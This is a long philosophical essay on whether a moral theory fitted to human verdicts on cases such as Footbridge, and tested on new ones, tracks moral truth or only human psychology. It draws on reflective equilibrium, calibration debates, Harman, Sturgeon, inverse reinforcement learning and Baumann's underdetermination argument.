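If researchers fit the AI's page of principles to three hundred verdicts and then score it on the same three hundred, a high score mostly shows that the fitting worked. We can call this the reuse charge. The mutual-support charge is that we may trust our verdicts on Footbridge and the surgeon only because they agree with each other. The echo charge is that judges who already believe that nobody may use another person merely as a means may condemn pushing the heavy man because of that belief, in which case their verdict is not independent evidence for it.

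Testing a theory on use-novel cases answers the reuse charge, because a verdict that played no part in building the theory can contradict it. It does not answer the mutual-support charge, because verdicts on new cases have no more authority than verdicts on old ones. It also does not answer the echo charge, because judges who hold a theory will apply it to unfamiliar cases as readily as to familiar ones. If the theory on the page is the one the judges already hold, it will predict their new verdicts very well whether or not it is true.

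### Galileo's telescope

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, regarded reflective equilibrium as ordinary scientific method under a new name, since scientists also adjust theories and data to each other. He described prediction as extending a known pattern to unknown cases. How much we should trust a prediction depends both on whether the theory has the pattern right and on how sure we are of the observations behind it.

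Cummins thought that intuitions fail as observations. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. The right response was to calibrate the telescope against something independent of it, by pointing it at things whose size, shape and distance people already knew and seeing what distortions it introduced. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, lists the conditions that Cummins set for calibrating intuitions. We need some correct answers about the subject that don't come from intuition or from any other source that itself needs calibrating, such as the intuitions of experts. They also can't be answers that everyone already accepts, since the test would then be pointless.

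Cummins thought that only a fully worked-out theory could supply such answers. But if we had a complete theory of right and wrong, we would not need intuitions. He concluded that intuition is useless, because "it can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

Irikefe replies that Galileo's telescope fails these conditions too. People knew the size and shape of objects on earth by sight, and eyes also need calibrating. The conditions would even discredit eyesight, because an ophthalmologist who asks a patient to read a chart relies on her own eyes to know what is on it. If a colleague has tested her eyes, the colleague's eyes need testing too.

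Weatherson suggested that we can check one sense against another, whereas it is hard to divide intuitions into kinds that check each other. Irikefe answers that hearing and smell need calibration as much as sight does, so on Cummins's conditions we cannot use them to check sight. Memory has the same problem, since we can check a memory against a diary only by remembering whose diary it is and how the entry began. We know many things by seeing and remembering them, so an argument that rules out sight and memory as sources of knowledge, along with intuition, proves too much.

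This is a good reply to Cummins's conditions, but moral intuition is still harder to check than sight. A stick half under water looks bent but feels straight, so we can use one sense to find mistakes in another even if nobody has shown that either is reliable. The closest parallel in ethics may be Huemer's contrast between formal principles and verdicts on particular cases, since different biases probably affect each.

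### Easy cases and unusual ones

Jonathan Weinberg and four colleagues proposed a less demanding kind of calibration in *Intuition & Calibration* (2012). We can sometimes calibrate an instrument by checking it where we already know the correct answers, then using an account of how it works to show that it is reliable elsewhere. For example, an astronomer can check a telescope on distant towers and use optics to show that it will work the same way on the moon. Weinberg and his colleagues thought philosophers had no good way of doing this for intuitions yet, though they might find one. Easy everyday intuitions could serve as the correct answers, but nobody had an account of how intuition works that would show it is also reliable in philosophers' unusual cases.

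Irikefe thinks we do have such an account. We judge a philosopher's case with the same capacity we use every day to tell that someone is being kind or cruel. The capacity should remain reliable as long as the case could easily happen in the actual world, just as an ordinary chess player can understand a new position because the board and pieces are the same.

As evidence of this continuity, Irikefe cites a 2015 study by Guy Kahane and colleagues. They gave participants four dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save more people, including Footbridge, and asked how acceptable they found six kinds of business misconduct, such as an underpaid executive padding his expenses by about $3,000 a year. People who were more lenient about the misconduct were somewhat more willing to endorse the sacrifice (a correlation of 0.25).

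This suggests that people bring some of the same attitudes to both kinds of case, but not that their verdicts on either are correct. Irikefe's account also starts from everyday judgements of cruelty and kindness, which are already moral judgements. So it may reassure someone who trusts ordinary moral verdicts but is unsure about verdicts on hospital pumps, but not someone who doubts moral verdicts in general.

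### The petrol gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her petrol gauge although she has never checked it. When she sees that it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right on this occasion. After many such occasions she infers that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. It is a bad way to check a gauge because she would have reached the same conclusion if the needle had been stuck.

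Stewart Cohen gave a similar example in 2002. A child worries that a red-looking table might be white with a red light shining on it. His father tells him that the table looks red, so it is red, and therefore it is not white with a red light shining on it. The child should not find this reassuring.

We would be bootstrapping if we took the majority's verdicts on a hundred cases as the correct answers and then graded the majority against them, because it would score 100% whatever it had decided.

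Testing a theory on new verdicts is better than this. Suppose Roxanne works out from past readings that her car uses a litre every twelve kilometres. The gauge now reads 50 litres, so she predicts that it will read 40 after 120 kilometres, and it does. If the needle had been stuck, her prediction would have failed, so its success is some evidence that the gauge responds to the fuel and that she is right about how fast the car uses it. But if the gauge always reads ten litres too high, her predictions will keep coming true until the car stops with ten litres showing. A moral theory fitted to consistently biased verdicts can likewise keep predicting them correctly, and ethics has no obvious equivalent of the car stopping to reveal the error.

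### When agreement is informative

Agreement between two sources can tell us more than one source's agreement with itself. Suppose two judges each get 60 per cent of yes-or-no verdicts right, make their mistakes independently, and consider an act that is as likely to be wrong as permitted. If they agree, the probability that they are right is

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.69.

If the second judge copies the first, the probability stays at 0.6. If each judge is right half the time, it is 0.5, and their agreement is no evidence either way. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, it falls to about 0.31, so their agreement is evidence *against* the verdict.

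We also can't tell how reliable the judges are from how often they agree. Two independent judges who are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on 82 per cent of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), but so will two who are each wrong 90 per cent of the time. In Huemer's example of the getaway car, two witnesses were unlikely to give the same wrong number plate by chance. But when the only possible answers are "permitted" and "wrong", any two mistaken judges will agree.

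Verdicts can therefore support each other, but only if we already have some reason to think they are better than guesses. Killoren (2012), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, compares Jeb, who decides whether an act is right by consulting his intuition, with Matt, who tosses a coin. Killoren argues that neither the psychological origins of our intuitions nor the extent of moral disagreement shows that Jeb's method is no better than Matt's. He admits this does not prove Jeb's method is better.

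Other beliefs face a similar difficulty. If we justify each belief by another, we must go on forever, argue in a circle, or stop at something we accept without further argument. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight thinks that reflective equilibrium combines the last two options. Considered judgements have some credibility of their own, though any may be wrong, and they gain more when they fit together. On this view, ethicists may start by giving careful verdicts some trust, as long as they are prepared to withdraw it.

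### Judges who already hold the theory

Rawls tried to prevent circularity by excluding any verdict that a judge had reached by consciously applying a principle. But people may apply a theory without realising it. Cummins thought that intuitions most plausibly come from tacit theories, and that these theories are very likely to be inaccurate.

People's existing commitments can affect their answers to even simple factual questions. Irikefe describes a survey in which Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed almost 700 American adults photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations and asked which showed more people. Fifteen per cent of Trump voters chose the half-empty scene at Trump's inauguration, compared with 3 per cent of people who had not voted. Commitment to a moral theory can presumably affect people's verdicts on cases too.

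Still, people do not always find their own theory's verdicts intuitive. Killoren notes that the utilitarian Peter Singer appears to have admitted to intuitions that conflict with his utilitarianism. Such intuitions clearly do not come from the theory he accepts, though they may come from his upbringing. Researchers can choose judges who hold different theories. If Kantians, utilitarians and people who have never studied ethics all give the verdict that the AI's page predicts, their explicit theories probably do not explain the agreement. The judges may still share a tacit theory, or an AI system may have influenced them all.

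### Daniels's independence constraint

We could also look for support beyond verdicts on cases. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, Daniels (1996, first published in 1979) argued that coherence between principles and verdicts is not enough, because the verdicts may reflect only class, culture, self-interest or historical accident. Wide reflective equilibrium therefore adds background theories, for example about what a person is or what morality is for. Under Daniels's independence constraint, these theories must support the principles on grounds partly independent of the verdicts that the principles already fit.

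The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that violates the constraint. Someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a principle of justice to that effect. She then offers two background theories in support of it, that nobody should be badly off except through their own genuine choice and that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together these support the principle, but if she believes the second only because she is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, the argument adds no support to that conviction. It would add support if her belief about responsibility came from what she had learned about the causes of human behaviour.

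D. W. Haslett objected that the constraint would encourage people to hold some of their judgements in reserve to use later as independent support. Knight replies that the constraint only prevents people from counting the same judgement twice, once in support of the principles and again in support of the background theories. In a predictive test, researchers hold verdicts back on purpose, which is harmless as long as they do not choose which ones by looking at what the theory implies.

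Daniels also wanted background theories to expose accidental generalisations, principles that happen to fit our verdicts without explaining anything. Michael DePaul replied that we could expose these just by considering enough cases. More cases will often do this, but only something like a background theory could distinguish a ban on killing from its consequentialized copy, since both give the same verdict in every case.

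### From harm to promises

The constraint is about background theories, but it suggests that we can make new cases more demanding by taking them from a different part of morality. Suppose an AI system sees only verdicts about harm and proposes two theories that fit them. According to the largest-loss theory, we should minimize the largest loss that any one person suffers, while according to the total-loss theory, we should minimize the sum of everyone's losses.

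We can give each loss a rough number: 1,000 for dying, 300 for going blind, 50 for losing a leg, 40 for a broken arm, 5 for a broken finger, and 1 for a bruise or a headache. In the last case below, Ben will lose 10 if he does not get a chair, and Carl will lose 11. Suppose the judges reach these verdicts:

| Case | Largest-loss theory | Total-loss theory | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Used to build the theories* | | | |
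| Break one person's finger to save another's life? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kill one person to save another's leg? | No | No | No |
| Break one person's arm to spare ten others a bruise each? | No | No | No |
| *New* | | | |
| Save one person's sight or cure 1,000 headaches? | Sight | Headaches | Sight |
| Give a chair to Ben, who was promised it, or to Carl? | Carl | Carl | Ben |

The medical case counts against the total-loss theory, and the promise counts against both theories. A defender of the largest-loss theory may reply that being let down is also a loss, worth, say, 3. Ben then stands to lose 13, so the theory favours him. The repaired theory fits the verdict on the chair, but it now also predicts that if Ben has died, we may break a promise to him whenever anyone would benefit even slightly, because nobody is let down. If the judges think that some promises to the dead still bind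 us, the repaired theory fails as well.

Correctly predicting verdicts about promises or distribution supports a theory more than another success with harm, because some possible sources of error, such as a horror of blood, are less likely to affect verdicts about promises. But other biases may affect all three. People find it hard to imagine large numbers, for example. If that is why the judges would rather save one person's sight than cure a thousand headaches, it might also affect their verdicts about harm to large groups. The largest-loss theory could then predict verdicts in both areas because the judges make the same mistake in each.

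### Coherent but absurd

In 2010 Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagined someone who sincerely judges that people are occasionally required to kill at random. This person might be calm, well informed and confident, and might adjust their principles and other judgements until they all cohered. They would then have reached reflective equilibrium, but their beliefs would still be unreasonable. Kelly and McGrath concluded that the method of reflective equilibrium has to start from reasonable judgements, and that making judgements cohere is not enough to make them reasonable.

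The objection applies equally to predictive tests. If three hundred verdicts come from people like this, a theory that captures their outlook will correctly predict the verdicts of others who share it, however new the cases are.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many defenders of reflective equilibrium refuse to exclude unreasonable judgements at the start because they think we should work out what counts as justified during the process. Wide reflective equilibrium also gives the random killer many chances to reconsider. Knight would have people consider how others judge and seek experiences that offset their biases. For example, a white middle-class man might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women.

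These requirements make an absurd result less likely, but a stubborn enough person could meet them all and still approve of random killing. We can refuse to use such people as judges, but we would be refusing because we find their verdicts absurd, which is itself a moral verdict.

### Who could grade a moral expert?

McGrath has raised a related problem about moral expertise. We can judge a weather forecaster by her record, but we have no comparable independent check on someone who claims to be a moral expert. We can compare the supposed expert's verdicts with our own, but where they differ, we cannot tell from the comparison who is wrong.

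Intuitions about chess are easier to assess. *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* points out that a grandmaster's feeling that White is winning is strong evidence because grandmasters have had consistent feedback from games won and lost. The philosopher Avner Baz, whom Irikefe quotes, similarly contrasts misperceiving something in everyday life, which may lead you to bump into it, with misjudging a philosopher's case, which risks only "bumping your head against the philosophical consensus".

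A moral theory tested against human verdicts scores worse wherever it is right and the people giving the verdicts are wrong. If someone had run such a test among eighteenth-century slaveholders, a theory that condemned slavery would have done badly.

A partial check is possible over time, because an intuition can be a prediction of what someone would believe after thinking for a few years. If a reformer's critics repeatedly come to accept her unpopular verdicts after long reflection, she has a track record that someone who merely agreed with her contemporaries would lack. The later verdicts are still human verdicts, but she could not simply have copied them from the people around her.

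*When do intuitions need to be reliable?* also argues that some intuitions are not predictions. Someone who calls a principle intuitive may only be expressing how compelling they find it, and then it would be a mistake to ask how reliable the intuition is. If all moral verdicts were like this, they would not need calibrating. But a theory that matched them would only have predicted what people find compelling, which is less than many moral realists hope for.

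### A unified theory of jokes

Makin (2012), in *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, rejects treating verdicts as evidence at all. He objects most to overruling an intuition because it conflicts with a principle that fits most of the others. He compares this to devising a unified theory of jokes and then announcing that a joke we all laugh at isn't funny.

Makin's argument depends on a distinction between evidence and reasons. Paw prints and an overturned bin are evidence that a raccoon is in the house, but they are not *why* it is there. If telling a story would hurt Jones's feelings, by contrast, that is why it would be wrong to tell it. Makin says we question a factual claim by asking "How do you know?" and a moral claim by asking "Why?" Showing that a principle fits many verdicts does not answer the second question.

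To show this, Makin invents the Rule of Open Doors: "Do that which maximizes the opening of doors." Even if it matched nine-tenths of our moral verdicts, nobody would give up the other tenth to fit the rule. He makes a similar complaint about Thomson's change of mind over Switch. She explained the usual verdict away by suggesting that people are too impressed by how undramatic it is to turn a trolley. But she admitted that she knew of no fully convincing account of why killing is worse than letting die. Makin asks what entitles her to reject the verdict instead of revising the principle.

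Makin goes too far in saying that it would be absurd to ask for evidence that a joke is funny. If a joke in a language we don't speak makes a whole theatre laugh, we have good evidence that it is funny, although the laughter doesn't make it funny. Makin could reply that we still don't see what is funny about it. Similarly, he thinks moral testimony can tell us that an act is wrong without giving us the skill to recognise the same wrong elsewhere. This is a fair point about understanding, but we can have evidence for a moral theory before we fully understand why it is true.

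The Rule of Open Doors is harder to dismiss. Suppose it correctly predicted ninety out of a hundred new verdicts. We would look for some hidden connection between doors and the things we care about, but we would not conclude that opening doors makes acts right, because it does not seem to be the kind of thing that could. Predictive success is not enough if the principle makes no sense as a reason. Makin accepts that most of the principles ethicists propose have some appeal in themselves, and his argument is weaker against those. If the principles on the AI's page concern harm, consent and promises, we can at least recognise these as reasons, and new cases can show whether they apply as widely as the page implies.

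### Can the theory still fail?

Roxanne's original check on her gauge was worthless because no reading could have counted against the gauge. A moral theory can fail a test on use-novel cases, as both loss theories did in the case of the promised chair, so the test is not circular in that way. But it is still circular in a narrower way, because human moral judgement supplies both the verdicts used to build the theory and those used to test it. If the people who gave the two sets of verdicts share a mistake, new cases cannot expose it.

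Linguists face a similar circularity. They write a grammar to fit the sentences that native speakers accept, then test it by asking native speakers about new sentences. This is not a serious problem for them, because what speakers accept largely settles what is grammatical. The circularity in ethics would be harmless too if reflective verdicts settled what is right in the same way. Otherwise, a theory could match every reflective verdict and still be false.

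## Would successful prediction show moral truth or only human psychology?

A moral theory that keeps predicting people's reflective verdicts must be getting something right, but perhaps only about human psychology. Harman's 1977 argument makes this a serious possibility. He thought that an onlooker's upbringing and psychology explain why she judges it wrong to burn a cat, whether or not it really is wrong. His argument relies on a view of evidence that a Harvard lecture handout (2022) spells out. On this view, a fact is evidence for something it doesn't entail only if that thing is part of the fact's best explanation. A proton, for example, is part of the best explanation of the vapour trail a physicist sees.

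In *Ethics and observation*, Harman pointed out that "observation" can mean either what the onlooker observes, that the children are acting wrongly, or the event of her thinking so. A principle against causing unnecessary suffering may explain why the act is wrong, but it does not seem to explain why she thought it was. This matters for predictive tests, because researchers who collect verdicts are recording people's thoughts.

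Harman considered whether the children might be burning the cat because doing so is wrong, in which case the wrongness would help explain their action. He replied that their *belief* that it is wrong would explain the action instead. He also thought that ethics is worse off than mathematics, because physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, whereas nobody seems to need moral principles to explain any observation.

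### Does wrongness explain anything?

The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon replied to Harman in 1985 with a test of whether an assumption is relevant to explaining a fact. If it is irrelevant, the fact would have been the same even if the assumption had been false. In one of his examples, discussed in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009), Hitler would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews if he had not been morally depraved, so his depravity seems relevant to explaining what he did.

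Sturgeon also used the history of slavery as an example, in a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022). Slavery was very old and existed throughout the New World, but vigorous and widespread moral opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France, and French- and English-speaking North America. Sturgeon thought that the badness of slavery helps explain this, and that the movement against it would have grown more slowly if slavery had been less bad.

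The burning cat passes the test too. Two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So to imagine that the children were not acting wrongly, we have to imagine them doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and then the onlooker would not have condemned them. (An onlooker who disliked children and condemned whatever they did would be an exception.)

Harman may instead have been asking whether the onlooker would still have thought the children's act wrong if they had done exactly the same thing and it had not been wrong. Sturgeon granted that she might. But this assumes that our basic moral beliefs are wildly mistaken, and a physicist whose basic theories were wildly mistaken would also go on "seeing" protons that were not there.

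This is a good reply to the charge that ethics has a special problem. It helps less in deciding whether a particular set of verdicts is correct, because we apply Sturgeon's test using the moral beliefs we already have. Someone in Kant's day who believed in unequal marriage could apply it too. He could condemn a wife for disobeying her husband and reason that if she had not been acting wrongly, she would have obeyed, and he would not have condemned her. Given his beliefs, the wrongness of disobedience passes the test as easily as the wrongness of cruelty does given ours.

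Another worry, mentioned on MIT OpenCourseWare, is that in each of Sturgeon's examples an ordinary fact seems to explain as much as the moral one. For example, the suffering of enslaved people may explain the opposition to slavery without the further fact that slavery was wrong.

### A moral grammar

Harman only sketched how psychology might explain our verdicts. John Mikhail's moral grammar is a more ambitious theory, a set of rules that predicts people's verdicts on new cases. Mikhail offers it as psychology, not ethics. Marc Hauser and colleagues have taken a similar approach to trolley problems.

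Thomson's 1985 principle is that a bystander may make an existing threat fall on fewer people if the means infringe nobody's rights. Putting the words "People will judge that" in front of it turns it from an ethical claim into a psychological one. Both versions fit the common verdicts on Switch and Footbridge. If people accept a rescue of this sort only when it redirects an existing threat, both also lead us to expect that people will reject the hospital pump, which creates a new threat.

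But the two versions don't predict these verdicts in the same way. The psychological version predicts them by itself, while the ethical version implies only that some acts are permissible and others are wrong. To predict what people will think, we have to add the assumption that they can tell the difference. The verdicts therefore test the ethical version and this assumption together, as Duhem observed of hypotheses in physics. A psychologist can explain the same verdicts with fewer assumptions, which is Harman's challenge again.

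A psychological explanation of moral verdicts doesn't show that they are false. Psychologists could write rules that predict people's answers to sums, including the mistakes they make when they forget to carry a digit. Those rules would describe only psychology, but many of the answers they predicted would still be correct. We can tell which answers are mistakes because we can count objects or prove the correct answer. A moral grammar would likewise predict both sound and mistaken verdicts, but we have no comparable way to tell which are which.

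### Truth or a shared error?

Suppose the AI's one-page theory matches 18 of 20 verdicts that weren't used to build it. One explanation is that the theory is true and people track the truth fairly well, which gives each verdict a 0.9 chance of matching. Another is that the theory describes an error that people share, which may also give each verdict a 0.9 chance of matching. A third is that the theory is overfitted to the original verdicts, so each new one has only a 0.6 chance of matching.

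If the cases are independent, the result favours the truth explanation over overfitting by

(0.9^18 × 0.1^2) / (0.6^18 × 0.4^2) ≈ 92 to 1.

It favours shared error over overfitting by the same 92 to 1. The ratio between truth and shared error is exactly one, and would still be one after 180 matches in 200.

The test may still provide evidence about truth. Each row of the following table starts with a 40 per cent probability of overfitting and divides the remaining 60 per cent differently between truth and shared error.

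| Truth before | Shared error before | Truth after | Shared error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 12% | 79% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 6% | 54% | 10% | 89% |

The theory becomes more likely to be true in every row, because success nearly rules out overfitting. But its probability of being true cannot rise above what it would have been at the start if we had already ruled out overfitting. Someone who began by thinking that people's moral judgement is probably corrupt should therefore take the success as good evidence for the theory as psychology, but still doubt it as ethics.

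To separate truth from shared error, we need evidence that is more probable on one explanation than on the other. Suppose someone thinks that people condemn pushing the heavy man only because physical contact upsets them. On that explanation, there might be a 0.8 chance that the majority verdict will change if the rescuer uses a remote-controlled trapdoor instead, compared with 0.2 on the rival explanation. If the verdict changed in four of five such pairs of cases, the result would favour the contact explanation by 64 to 1.

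We would then have strong evidence that physical contact influences people's verdicts. To conclude that it leads them into *error*, we must also assume that physical contact doesn't matter morally. Most people would grant this, but it is a moral assumption that did not come from the experiment.

### Separating values from biases

Researchers who try to teach AI systems what people want have run into a similar problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a computer infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. The function scores each possible action by how well it serves what the person wants. Researchers usually assume that people choose the best action, perhaps with random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the computer has to infer their biases along with their values.

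Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. They show that any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the right planner. For example, the planner might ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless. They already assume that we can predict everything the person will do, so observing more behaviour wouldn't help us tell what the person wants.

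It is natural to respond that we should choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function. They argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are very simple. We could describe someone who keeps eating chocolate in any of these ways:

- She wants nothing, and eating chocolate is just what she does.
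- She wants to do exactly what she does, whatever it is, and succeeds perfectly.
- She hates chocolate, and reliably does what she least wants to do.

The last description reverses both the sensible reward function and the sensible planner, and the two reversals cancel out. It is about as simple as the sensible description, because a program that picks the lowest score is about as long as one that picks the highest.

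Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible description is more complicated than the simplest absurd ones, because an account of human biases must contain so much detail. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is not conclusive, because human behaviour is itself complicated, and the shortest way to generate it may be through a sensible account of people's values and biases. The reversed description is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

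The result is about preferences, but the same reasoning applies to moral verdicts if moral facts replace the reward function and people's errors replace the planner. There may be no moral facts, and people's verdicts may just be what their psychology produces, as Harman feared. Or people may never be wrong, or they may get everything backwards, so that cruelty is right. Each of these possibilities fits every verdict anyone will ever give. So a theory could predict human verdicts perfectly, and be the simplest theory that does, without showing which verdicts are errors.

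Yet people constantly judge that others are biased, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that they did not learn these "normative assumptions" from observation alone. Rawls's conditions for competent judges rely on such assumptions. When he excluded judges who had something to gain from a verdict, he assumed that self-interest distorts moral judgement more often than it improves it.

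These assumptions don't have to be perfect, but serious mistakes in them matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out, for several standard models of human behaviour, how far a person can depart from the model before using it leads to false conclusions about what they want. Nobody has done this for moral judgement, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the departures without already knowing some moral truths.

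### Taking the verdicts at face value

The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö is more optimistic. In *Truth in Ethics, Truth in Science*, he holds that truth is the same thing in both fields and that only the data differ, since scientists rely on observations and ethicists on considered moral intuitions. An observation is evidence for a scientific theory if the theory best explains it. In the same way, we may accept a moral theory as the best explanation of our considered intuitions.

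Tännsjö and Harman seem to disagree mainly about what needs explaining. Harman asks why people *think* that pushing the heavy man is wrong, and psychology may answer that completely. Psychology doesn't answer the question of why it *is* wrong, but a moral principle might. *Inference to the Best Explanation and Justification in Ethics*, a 1997 University of Wisconsin dissertation, defends a similar method. It treats such moral explanation as analogous to scientific explanation, not as an instance of it, and uses it to explain what people believe rather than the fact that they believe it.

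We can ask why pushing the man is wrong only if we already accept that it is, just as a physicist has to start from how things look. Huemer's *Ethical Intuitionism* offers a reason to start from that judgment. He regards an intuition as a kind of appearance, and he thinks we may trust appearances until we have grounds for doubt.

This is a reasonable place to start, but it does not rule out shared error. Tännsjö and Huemer can be confident from the start that careful verdicts are mostly right, which puts them near the top row of the table above. For them, a successful prediction is good evidence of truth. But the confidence that takes them from 50 to 79 per cent comes from their trust in intuition, not from the 18 matches.

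Psychology might weaken that trust. According to *Fresh Air?*, Peter Singer thinks research by the psychologist Joshua Greene and others shows that we should not treat moral intuitions as data at all, which would also undermine reflective equilibrium. The narrower conclusion that we should discount only intuitions with suspicious causes would be easier to defend. Tännsjö himself notes that there is little agreement about when to trust moral intuitions.

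### What success would show on different views of moral truth

Naturalist realists, such as Richard Boyd and Peter Railton, think moral facts are a kind of natural fact, perhaps facts about what meets human needs. Harman left room for this view. He pointed out that facts about the average American never explain why we observe anything about a particular American, yet we can still have evidence about the average American. Railton (1998), in *Moral explanation and moral objectivity*, suggests how moral properties could help explain people's values, beliefs, conduct and practices.

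If naturalists are right, we may be able to separate truth from shared error. Suppose wrong acts are those that frustrate human needs. Researchers could then check whether the acts that the AI's page condemns frustrate those needs, without asking for anyone's moral verdict. But they would first have to know that wrongness consists in frustrating human needs, and philosophers usually argue for such claims by appealing to verdicts.

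Sharon Street has objected to Boyd that another community might have used its word for "good" to pick out a different natural property, and that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would make one use better than the other. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses Williamson's reply that both communities could still be stating truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If so, the AI's page might be true of what we call wrong, and a different page might pass the same test in the other community and be true of what they call wrong, so passing the test wouldn't show which page a person should live by.

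Non-naturalist realists believe that moral truths are not part of the natural world that scientists study. If such truths have no effects, they cannot cause anyone's verdicts, so Harman's challenge is especially serious for this view. Evolutionary explanations of moral belief raise much the same doubt. *Moral explanation* (Majors 2007) advises non-naturalists to stay open to the possibility that moral properties have effects. Non-naturalists can also hold that we discover moral truths by thinking, as we do in mathematics. Either way, a successful prediction supports the truth of a theory only to the extent that we have independent reason to trust people's moral judgement.

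Other philosophers think that reflective verdicts help to make moral claims true. On an ideal-observer view, an act is wrong if a fully informed and impartial judge would condemn it, and some constructivists hold that moral truth is whatever suitable reflection would lead to. On these views, a verdict that survived ideal reflection could not be mistaken. Real people's verdicts could still be wrong, but only if they differed from the verdicts those people would reach in ideal conditions.

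The size of that gap limits how often a successful theory can be wrong. Suppose the AI's page matches real people's careful verdicts in 90 cases out of 100, and those verdicts match the ideal ones in 95. The page must then match the ideal verdicts, and so be right, in at least 85. Predictive success would be much better evidence of moral truth on this view than on non-naturalist realism, but nobody can survey ideal judges to check the 95. The person who calmly and coherently approves of random killing is also a problem. If ideal judges can disagree that deeply, we have to say whose reflection counts, and we may need moral judgement to decide.

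Expressivists hold that someone who calls an act wrong is primarily expressing disapproval or telling people not to do it, rather than describing anything. Harman considered a view like this and remarked that we don't expect to explain observations by exclaiming "Alas!" or ordering someone to close the door. For an expressivist, a theory that predicts reflective verdicts has predicted which attitudes people will have, and there is no further fact for the prediction to confirm.

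Successful prediction could still matter to an expressivist in practice. If a friend always knows which films I will like, I have a reason to take her recommendations, even if there is no fact about which films are good. Similarly, people who want to act on the attitudes they would have after careful thought could use the AI's page to save themselves some of that thinking. They might call the page true, meaning only that they accept it. But they could not use its success to argue with someone whose reflective attitudes were different.

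On all of these views, a match with verdicts alone does not show *why* acts are wrong. An ideal judge might condemn an act without endorsing the page's reasons, and a deontically equivalent theory would match the same verdicts but give different reasons for them.

### Baumann's argument for scepticism

Baumann has turned this last difficulty into an argument against moral realism. Baumann, in *Skeptical Repercussions*, adapts it from a well-known argument against realism in science:

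1. Even our best moral theories have deontically equivalent rivals.
2. Some of those rivals are just as believable.
3. When two rival theories are equally believable, we should not believe either.

It follows that we should not believe even our best moral theories. The argument is against realists who think we can *know* moral truths. Someone who holds only that such truths exist could accept the conclusion.

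One response to underdetermination is to deny that theories with the same verdicts are rivals, as Quine did in science. If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new book seems to contradict the old one, but it only uses the words differently. Quine proposed treating all theories with the same observable consequences this way. Baumann compares this with Dreier's view that a consequentialized theory and its original are notational variants, but thinks it works less well in ethics. We understand the word "electron" mainly through physical theory, whereas people had an idea of a good outcome long before anyone consequentialized a moral theory. When Kantians deny that acts are right because their outcomes are good, they mean "good" in that familiar sense.

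Realists can also reject the second premise by appealing to theoretical virtues such as simplicity. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen denies that such virtues are signs of truth, even in science. On his view, they may give us practical reasons to use a theory, but no reason to believe it. Baumann thinks moral sceptics don't need to make this claim. Since a moral theory covers all acts, they need to find only one rival that ties with the best theory.

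He adds that simplicity has a better record in science. Kepler's ellipses gave a simpler picture of the planets than circles upon circles did, and later evidence supported them. Ethicists have no such successes. But their absence is only weak evidence that simplicity is irrelevant to moral truth, because ethicists don't get the kind of later evidence that could have vindicated a simple theory. The objection therefore doesn't refute Zhao's argument that realists may treat simplicity as a sign of truth, though that argument can't help us choose between equally simple theories, as Parfit's three seem to be.

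The third premise is more controversial, because a critic could say that one of the theories is true although we may never know which. We accept this about some questions in science. The number of stars in the universe is presumably either odd or even, even though we can't count them. Baumann thinks that ethics is more like the meaning of words. It is hard to believe that a word in our own language has a correct meaning that no speaker could ever discover. We can't count the stars because they are too far away and our instruments are too poor, but that doesn't explain why we would be unable to discover what makes everyday acts right or wrong.

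Baumann takes this argument from the philosopher Crispin Wright. Folke Tersman has replied that some people may miss moral truths because they hold false moral principles. Baumann answers that this could explain disagreements about particular acts, but that in a case of underdetermination people disagree only about the fundamental explanations. Realists therefore cannot attribute the disagreement to a false deeper principle.

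Still, something can be part of everyday life and very hard to explain. Everyone is familiar with consciousness, and philosophers still disagree about what explains it after centuries of argument, but few conclude that nothing does. Baumann has a stronger argument against realists who claim to *know* the right explanation. He asks how they can know it when equally capable people disagree, no verdict could count against their explanation, and it has no overall advantage in simplicity or any other virtue.

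### Believing the verdicts without the theory

Perhaps realists can settle for knowing which acts are right without knowing why. Parfit hoped that agreement among the best theories would make us more confident in their shared verdicts. Baumann disagrees. The theories contradict each other, so at most one is true, and he argues that support from false theories gives us no further reason to accept a verdict.

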